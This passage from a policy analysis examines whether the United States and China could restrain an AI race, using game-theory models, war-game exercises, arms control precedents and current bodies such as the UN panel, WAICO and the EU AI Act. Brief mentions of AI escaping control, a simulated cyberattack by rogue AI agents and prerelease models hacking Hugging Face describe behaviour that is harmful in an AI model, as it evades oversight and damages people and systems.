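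So Kreps may be right about the early, uncertain stage of a race and wrong about its final stage. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe such a shift in the atomic bomb's development. American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on fission while nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and they accepted greater risks to finish it. When the model appeared in 2023, many experts still expected human-level AI to be decades away. If AI is about to automate AI research, as *Pacing the Frontier* warned, decisiveness may be rising, and a disclosure agreement that would have calmed the race a few years ago could now intensify it.

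The paper's Cold War examples are suggestive but don't test its model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' four, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Honest Soviet figures might have prevented some of that buildup. But the danger here was a larger arsenal rather than an untested technology, and the paper has only one example for each combination of secrecy and closeness.

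In a variation on the model that is more relevant to companies, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Every competitor then invests less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the others. The Hugging Face hack showed that a developer can do damage without winning the race or even releasing anything.

### Paying a rival in discoveries

A leader might also persuade its rival to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft from GovAI, models a bargain named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. In each period, two states decide whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful advance, a failure that harms both states, or the two together. Any advance could be "transformative" AI,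 which ends the race, but nobody knows beforehand which one it will be.

Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. If the bargain holds, the leader is sure to finish first, the follower gets useful technology without having to develop it, and both suffer fewer failures.

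Whether the two sides would agree depends on the gap between them. In one numerical example, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the follower would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader is safe enough not to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are so valuable that even a distant follower would keep researching. If those advances are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind will give up or take whatever the leader offers. High stakes can help the two sides agree. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share at any distance because a race no longer worried it enough.

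Paying the follower to stop racing doesn't always work as a substitute for sharing discoveries. If the follower stops, the gap widens until the leader can stop paying, so the follower foresees this and refuses. If the leader shares discoveries instead, the follower stays close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Under Amodei's entente proposal, the democracies would make China an offer only after they were ahead, when China would have little left to threaten them with.

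If the Goldilocks effect applies to the United States and China, chip controls that widen the American lead could make Washington less willing to offer anything, and a Chinese success like Kimi K3 could make it more willing. Some versions of the bargain still work when the leader can't tell whether the follower is secretly doing research, especially if transformative AI is a long way off. But Beijing would have to accept that the United States will develop it first, which is what Beijing would fear most if it believed that being first brings a decisive advantage. The bargain would also let the leader continue at full speed, so it offers little to people whose main worry is that an American AI will escape control.

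### Where the payoffs come from

No one has measured the payoffs in any of these models. Researchers choose them, and their choice can determine the result. In an assurance game, cooperating may be worthwhile only if the other side is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate, or the threshold may be as low as one-ninth, depending on payoffs that intelligence agencies can't observe. The models are most useful for showing what someone who favours or opposes an agreement has to believe, though they can't show which of those beliefs is true.

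These models also can't serve as evidence that states copy companies. Armstrong and colleagues call their players "teams", and the same equations apply whether a team is OpenAI or China, so the resemblance between the two races is built into the model. Governments are also not single players. In January 2026, the White House and the House Foreign Affairs Committee took opposing positions on chip sales to China. A model with one payoff for "the United States" leaves out that disagreement and any company that profits from it. Gan has separately modelled how long a pause agreement would last.

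### People in the players' seats

Simulation exercises replace the rational players of game models with real people. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, comes closest to covering both races. Participants play states such as China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators oversaw 43 games in about four years, up to July 2024. They repeatedly saw races make the world less stable and found corporate and national interests hard to align. They came to believe that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding a catastrophe.

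The most alarming pattern is war, and Katzke and Futerman cite the game as evidence that states falling behind regularly attack the leader. The facilitators attributed this to the lack of an earlier treaty protecting other states' autonomy, without which a state outside the leader's alliance could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. That supports the argument for negotiating before anyone is close to winning. But the game is weak evidence of how likely war is, because its designers decided how powerful AI would become. Players who have just learned that a rival is about to gain overwhelming power also have little reason to hold back in a game that ends the same day, while real leaders could lose their own cities.

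RAND has run many more exercises, but with a narrower range of players. Girven reports that in its first year, RAND's "Day After AGI" programme ran nine crisis scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players each time, including policymakers, researchers and people from industry. The total number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

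In Two Moonshots, the scenario most relevant to a race, players act as senior national security officials advising the US president. They first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Players often recommended investing capital in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. The exercise makes such responses likely, since it presents a foreign threat and then a company that needs help, but it does show how easily concern about China can lead officials to support a developer.

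Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. All the players had received the same briefing, so their advice differed largely because their beliefs about AI did, which in game-theory terms led them to assign different payoffs. Six runs are too few to show how often real officials would choose either course.

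Other RAND scenarios leave out the race. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council responds to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such a crisis would give Washington and Beijing a common enemy, but it would reveal little about whether they could have agreed to prevent it.

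Two Moonshots has a similar gap because it scripts both China and the American company. No player can lobby the officials on the company's behalf or respond to them as China. A team that recommends an understanding with China therefore does not learn whether China would accept one.

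## The record of earlier agreements between rival states

Rival states have mostly accepted very few limits on their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this puzzling because the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to arm less could have shared the savings.

Arms control agreements between rivals are rare, and this is usually blamed on fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman think that fear only partly explains it, because a state can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections. But an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, so the states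 reach no agreement.

### How much detection an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, the first state will keep an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the new weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival notices work that has not yet succeeded. S is the amount the agreement saves both states, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the gain from having the weapon rather than being punished, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

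Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the rival must have at least a 22 percent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the rival needs a 63 percent chance. Fast progress therefore makes AI harder to limit, because a few months of undetected work can achieve more.

Coe and Vaynman's model predicts an agreement without inspections when satellites and spies can detect violations well enough. When they can't, it predicts an agreement with inspections if the inspections reveal little beyond compliance, and no agreement if the inspections reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

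If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat. Either state would see a violation by the other at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. High stakes alone would therefore not rule out a deal on AI, provided that a state that had paused could restart its programme without losing time.

### The evidence for the trade-off

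Coe and Vaynman test the theory on negotiations in three settings, using archives, memoirs and histories to find out what officials feared.

- **Iraq, 1990 to 2003.** Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both hid his weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he obstructed the visits. Washington took this as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.
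- **The great powers between the world wars.** They limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to bombers, and Britain opposed inspections that would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down.
- **The Cold War.** Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once satellites could do the counting. Mobile missiles still required inspectors. Washington proposed letting them go anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this in its own factories. The INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, became possible after American officials devised narrower inspections. They included a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without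 revealing the design of permitted ones.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, according to a calculation from the National Military Capabilities dataset. This shows that the cases are important, but not that the trade-off caused the spending. Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differed in period, weapons and governments, which is a reasonable test of whether the theory applies widely. However, they did not count every failed negotiation to see how many failed because of the trade-off.

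AI looks more like interwar aircraft than like battleships. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. The idea builds on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), their earlier work on technology with both civilian and military uses. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces, but inspecting a frontier model might reveal algorithms and training data that both the country's companies and its armed forces depend on. This argument is strongest against agreements that require inspectors to examine models, and weaker against a limit on chips, which inspectors might be able to count without reading any code.

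### Five cases

| Agreement | What it limited | How parties checked | What followed a violation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | An international body would have run the work itself | It never took effect | The Soviet Union rejected it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | International inspections of civilian nuclear sites | Inspectors reported North Korea to the Security Council | Still in force |
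| START, 1991, and New START, 2010 | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Washington withheld its own data and inspections | New START expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspectorate | Accusations and one admission | Still in force |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | Pressure on the offender | Still in force |

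### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed that an international body control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss why the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance.

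A pause agreement could fail for the reason Boudreaux and colleagues give. If the United States proposed a pause now, it would be asking China to stay several months behind, and the Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times already suspected that the American companies' appeals were meant to keep China behind.

In 1946 Washington also controlled its nuclear programme and could propose handing it over, whereas its frontier AI today belongs to companies that it would have to compel or compensate. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that international organisations are often ill-suited, or even opposed, to direct participation by private firms, so the UN would be an awkward place to involve them. AI has also caused nothing like Hiroshima, which made radical proposals respectable for a few years, although the Baruch Plan failed even then.

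### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was a more modest bargain. It let five states keep nuclear weapons while almost all others promised not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of eventual disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

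North Korea provides the main test of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit terms. Article X lets a state leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). North Korea gave notice in 1993 but withdrew the notice before the three months were up. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and did not need to give further notice. A month later, the IAEA's board declared it in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council (*UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 2011). Many states still do not recognise the withdrawal, but this did not prevent North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job by exposing the problem, but it was up to other governments to stop North Korea.

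The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a popular model for AI agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks it and the chemical weapons treaty as the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are hard to do without and only a few suppliers can make them. But chips give off no radiation that a detector could find. A model's weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied, so a thief can obtain a model without a chip factory.

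Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were already vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. It restrained those countries far more than the superpowers themselves. It is therefore a better precedent for an American-Chinese agreement to keep dangerous AI away from other states and terrorists than for an agreement to stop their own race.

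### START and its successors

The START treaties restrained the rivals themselves. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reported that each side carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed in the first year, and that the two exchanged 1,800 notifications. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover each one, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The covers let inspectors confirm the number without seeing the design, which is how the treaty dealt with Coe and Vaynman's problem.

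The inspections stopped long before the treaty expired. Both countries suspended them during the Covid pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. It found no sign that Russia had broken out of the limits, but reported for three years running that it could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes that treaties between two states can avoid the gridlock of larger ones but may break down over outside events. An AI agreement could break down in the same way over a crisis in Taiwan.

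Three years without inspections would do much more damage to an AI agreement than to a nuclear arms agreement. Missiles and submarines change slowly, and states can still count many of them by satellite, whereas AI went from the first version of ChatGPT to Gemini 3 Pro in three years.

New START had a ten-year term and one possible extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021, so it expired for good on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Trump wanted a new treaty instead, and his officials wanted to include China. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the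 Arms Control Association complained in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no arms control negotiations.

China refuses to join nuclear disarmament talks "at this stage" because it thinks the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile of warheads in the low 600s. This is a discouraging precedent, since China is behind in AI too and could demand to catch up before accepting any limits. Dodge and Hochberg, however, expect an AI slowdown to suit China. China's response would depend largely on whether the terms kept it behind or let it catch up.

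An AI agreement would also need withdrawal terms suited to a technology that changes faster than nuclear weapons. START required six months' notice of withdrawal and New START three. Three months is short compared with the time needed to build a missile force, but it is almost half the average time gap between American and Chinese models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months for an AI agreement, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke also examined eight earlier arrangements and found that none specified the conditions that would fulfil its purpose and allow its limits to end. This omission matters more for an AI pause than for nuclear arms limits, because many supporters of a pause intend it to be temporary.

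### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons and now has 189 parties, but it has no inspectorate. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for other states to do the same. The Soviet Union signed the convention but ran a large secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin later admitted as Russia's president. No state, including the Soviet Union, has used the clause that allows withdrawal with three months' notice, and a government that expects to cheat undetected has no reason to use it.

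Governments tried to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol, partly because it feared exposing military and commercial secrets. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe therefore affected private laboratories as well as military bases. Since then, the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia has accused the United States. Without inspectors, outsiders have little way to settle such disputes.

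The ban on biological weapons is probably the closest precedent for an agreement that restricts AI software directly. A laboratory can work on vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment, just as a data centre can train a medical model or a military one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that limits on military AI will be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and develops quickly. But a biological weapons laboratory can be small, whereas the largest training runs are hard to hide, so the comparison is more worrying for models that are cheap to train than for the largest ones.

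### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, often cited as the most successful environmental treaty, required states to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It had to restrain private companies, as an AI agreement would. Parties restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Manufacturers found affordable substitutes for most uses, and richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch.

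States report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can also measure these chemicals in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

Trade measures could work for AI as well, since a group of countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could offer access to countries that accepted limits. The main difference is that companies could replace CFCs and keep their customers, because refrigerators work about as well with other coolants. The most capable AI model has no harmless substitute, although narrower systems might provide some of its benefits in medicine or science. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, and their emissions can be detected in the atmosphere,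 unlike a secret training run.

The ozone negotiators also had more time. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research on the ozone layer without setting binding limits, which followed two years later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for research to come first, and would impose limits at the start, then let a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing them.

### Low stakes or easy counting

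Sceptics argue that rivals agree only to limits that matter little to them. An August paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Dodge and Hochberg, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep the process going. New START only partly supports the claim about violations. The United States publicly declared Russia non-compliant and retaliated, but the treaty remained in force for three years while Washington could not confirm the number of Russian warheads.

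Rival states have limited even their most important weapons when they could count them. They did this with battleships, which were central to naval power in 1922, and with nuclear missiles, the most important weapons the superpowers had. They did worse with biological weapons, which many officers considered of little military use, because nobody could check compliance. In these cases, ease of counting explains success better than low stakes do.

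Still, the nuclear agreements left each superpower able to destroy the other, whereas an AI pause would require both to give up what some of their officials regard as a chance at a decisive advantage. The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited defences that might have given one of them such an advantage. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew to build those defences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that borrows from the NPT, cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early, but no one expected those weapons to decide the balance of power.

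### A small and selective record

Few treaties offer evidence about verified restraint, and most of them concern nuclear weapons. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), more than a dozen nuclear agreements have required verification, but only two major agreements on other weapons have done so since the Second World War. One of those, on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed. Much of the evidence also comes from only two governments, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia).

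The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. Environmental treaties look much less promising if the example is the Paris Agreement on climate change, which the United States has left twice, rather than the Montreal Protocol. The same is true of nuclear treaties if the examples include the INF and Open Skies treaties, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists among those abandoned before New START faltered. Yet a treaty that lasts 30 years and then ends may have served its purpose. If AI needs only a few years of restraint while researchers work on safety, an agreement doesn't have to be permanent to succeed.

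Coe and Vaynman attribute the INF Treaty largely to better-designed inspections, but the successful round of talks also began in the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Vaynman's 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create an opportunity for arms control. Both explanations may be right, in which case better inspection technology would improve the prospects for an AI agreement but would not be enough to produce one if leaders did not want it.

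## What existing international AI bodies and agreements can and cannot do

No international body can send inspectors into an AI data centre, so AI has no equivalent of the INF Treaty's factory checks. Governments have nevertheless produced many AI organisations, summits and agreements since 2023. In 2026 the British think tank Chatham House reviewed efforts by the UN, the EU, the G20, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and others. It judged that "no such institution has delivered substantial progress on global AI governance" and that most lack the means to constrain powerful states and companies.

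The table compares seven arrangements on the points that would matter most in restraining a race.

| Arrangement | Are the US and China both in it? | Is it binding? | Does it cover the development of frontier models? | Can it demand information, inspect or penalise? | How quickly can it change its rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Yes, as UN members | No | It can study and discuss civilian models | No | One main report and one meeting a year |
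| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | Yes, but it sets no limits on AI | It may coordinate rules for civilian AI | No | A two-thirds vote is enough |
| AI summits | Both attend | No | Only through companies' voluntary promises | No | At each summit |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | US only | No | Members test models, some before release | No | Testers can revise methods at any time |
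| Council of Europe convention | US signed but has not ratified; China is outside | On states that ratify | Mostly exempts research before release | States must report; no inspections or fines | Slowly, since every party must accept an amendment |
| G7 and OECD reporting framework | US only | No | Asks developers how they manage risks | It asks questions, but answering is voluntary | First update took about 15 months |
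| EU AI Act | Neither, but it binds their companies in the EU | Yes | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, all three | The compute threshold can change without a new law |

Among existing international measures, only the EU AI Act can compel a frontier developer to do anything, and the EU's best developer, Mistral, is far behind the frontier.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both of its AI bodies in August 2025, without a vote. Their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits them to non-military AI, which excludes much of what the United States and China fear from each other.

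The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Each year it issues one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add shorter briefs. No more than two members may come from the same country, so at most four can come from the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and other groups for up to two days a year. Its co-chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion.

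The United States did not block the 2025 resolution, but in February 2026 it voted against the list of panel members, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to two.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who talked mostly about adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. More than 1,500 written submissions had arrived beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that want to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Unsurprisingly, most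 governments wanted a share of the technology more than limits on it, since few of them have a frontier developer to restrain.

In its first report, presented in Geneva, the panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Their caution may help to keep both superpowers reading the reports, but it leaves the Dialogue with the harder job of deciding how to respond.

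The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The General Assembly may then decide, in the session that opens in September 2027, whether either body continues. Neither body could oversee a pause agreement under its present mandate, even if both superpowers asked it to.

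### The Shanghai organisation

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's state news agency reported the signing under the headline *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), although the United States, where most of the world's AI is made, did not sign.

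Eight more countries had signed by 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) has 16 countries in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any EU member. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European industry, repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population, but national population figures suggest about 40 percent.

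Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. It creates two organs, a Council of member states, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat. Article 2 sets out broad purposes, such as making AI available to all and addressing its risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists what it may do:

- match countries that need AI products with countries that supply them
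- help members build up their own AI capacity
- align members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards
- encourage joint research and open-source AI
- promote global AI governance in step with the UN, and work with other international organisations.

None of these functions involves inspecting a laboratory, demanding a developer's test results or penalising a member. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day issue binding principles without a new treaty. Even then, China is the only signatory with frontier developers, so a WAICO limit on training frontier models would in practice restrict only Chinese companies, which China could do by itself.

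WAICO's Council tries to reach consensus first. If it can't, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. If all 37 signatories were members, 25 would have to attend, and 17 votes could then carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13 votes for the original 29 signatories, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 rounds up to 14.) These rules let WAICO act faster than a body in which any member can block a decision, so it could revise technical guidance quickly.

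The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. Magliveras worries that this is too few. With three members, two would make a quorum, and one could decide alone if the other abstained. A member must give at least a year's notice to leave, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though WAICO members have few obligations beyond their annual contribution. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals if this does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese developer could therefore help fund the body that aligns its customers' technical standards.

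China addressed frontier risks in Shanghai in a separate document that binds no one, including China. The chair's statement from the conference that followed the signing called for stronger safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

### Summits and testing institutes

The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, as did China's Zhipu, now Z.AI.

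Of these arrangements, the Seoul promise came closest to an international limit on developing frontier models, and it included a Chinese developer. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, no summit host had any authority to object.

Later summits paid more attention to investment and access. China signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to. A year later in Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI that contained no concrete commitments. The Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to hold hands on stage at the summit. Seven months later, both men endorsed a coordinated slowdown,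 which governments had not asked for at any summit. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027.

The Seoul meeting produced a lasting network of national AI safety and security institutes, which started work in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. The institutes employ people who can test whether a model helps with hacking or biological weapons, and they run joint exercises to make their results comparable. A future agreement would need that expertise, so the network may be useful despite its modest legal status.

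The American and British institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Their access to unreleased models still depends mostly on developers' consent. According to Tanner and colleagues, CAISI, the American institute, signed agreements to test models before release with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It has no such agreement with a Chinese developer. American and British testers could examine Kimi K3 because Moonshot, its Chinese developer, let everyone download it. If Chinese developers stopped letting the public download their best models, the testers would lose their main source of evidence about those models.

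### The Council of Europe convention and the G7 framework

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its 2024 AI convention is also open to other countries, and the United States signed it under Biden. China took no part. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2024). Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified it, but the Dutch Treaty Database records that the EU ratified it on 15 May (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). That counts as one of the five ratifications, but the convention still needs three from members because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe.

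Parties to the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. The main duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party can choose how to deal with the risks from other companies. The convention does not cover national defence, and it exempts national security activities and most research on systems not yet available for use. A government could therefore comply fully with the convention while a private company on its territory trained the most powerful model ever made. Parties must report on what they have done, and they meet to discuss it, but the convention has no inspectors or fines.

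The G7's reporting framework deals with frontier developers more directly. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023, and the OECD has run it since February 2025. Developers answer a standard set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers so outsiders can compare companies' precautions. A developer can decline to take part, or give a vague answer, without penalty.

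Governments updated the framework in May 2026 to draw on more sources of data and to encourage use of the OECD's categories for AI incidents. A month later, the G7 leaders met executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies at Évian in France. Their discussions included incident sharing, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' final texts did not mention the framework.

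### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission may demand documents and evaluate the model. Since August 2026, it may also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

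The threshold can miss capable models that took little compute to train. By Epoch AI's estimates, it covers Grok 4 but not the similarly capable Kimi K2 Thinking. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky, and can change the threshold without a new law. A treaty on frontier AI would need a similar way to update its technical limits.

The Act affects a race between developers only when their models reach the market. It does not apply to military AI. A company can also train a model in Texas or Hangzhou and use it internally without selling it in Europe. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were prerelease. If a developer ever automates AI research, it will probably do so first with unreleased models.

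The EU hoped that other countries would copy its AI Act, as many had copied its data protection law. Chatham House finds that this "Brussels effect" has not yet appeared in AI. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Most large developers have signed it, but Meta refused. Chatham House considers the code vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. But the Act's duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs, so it matters more whether the EU will fine a large American company while depending on the United States for its defence.

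### Why the bodies are weak

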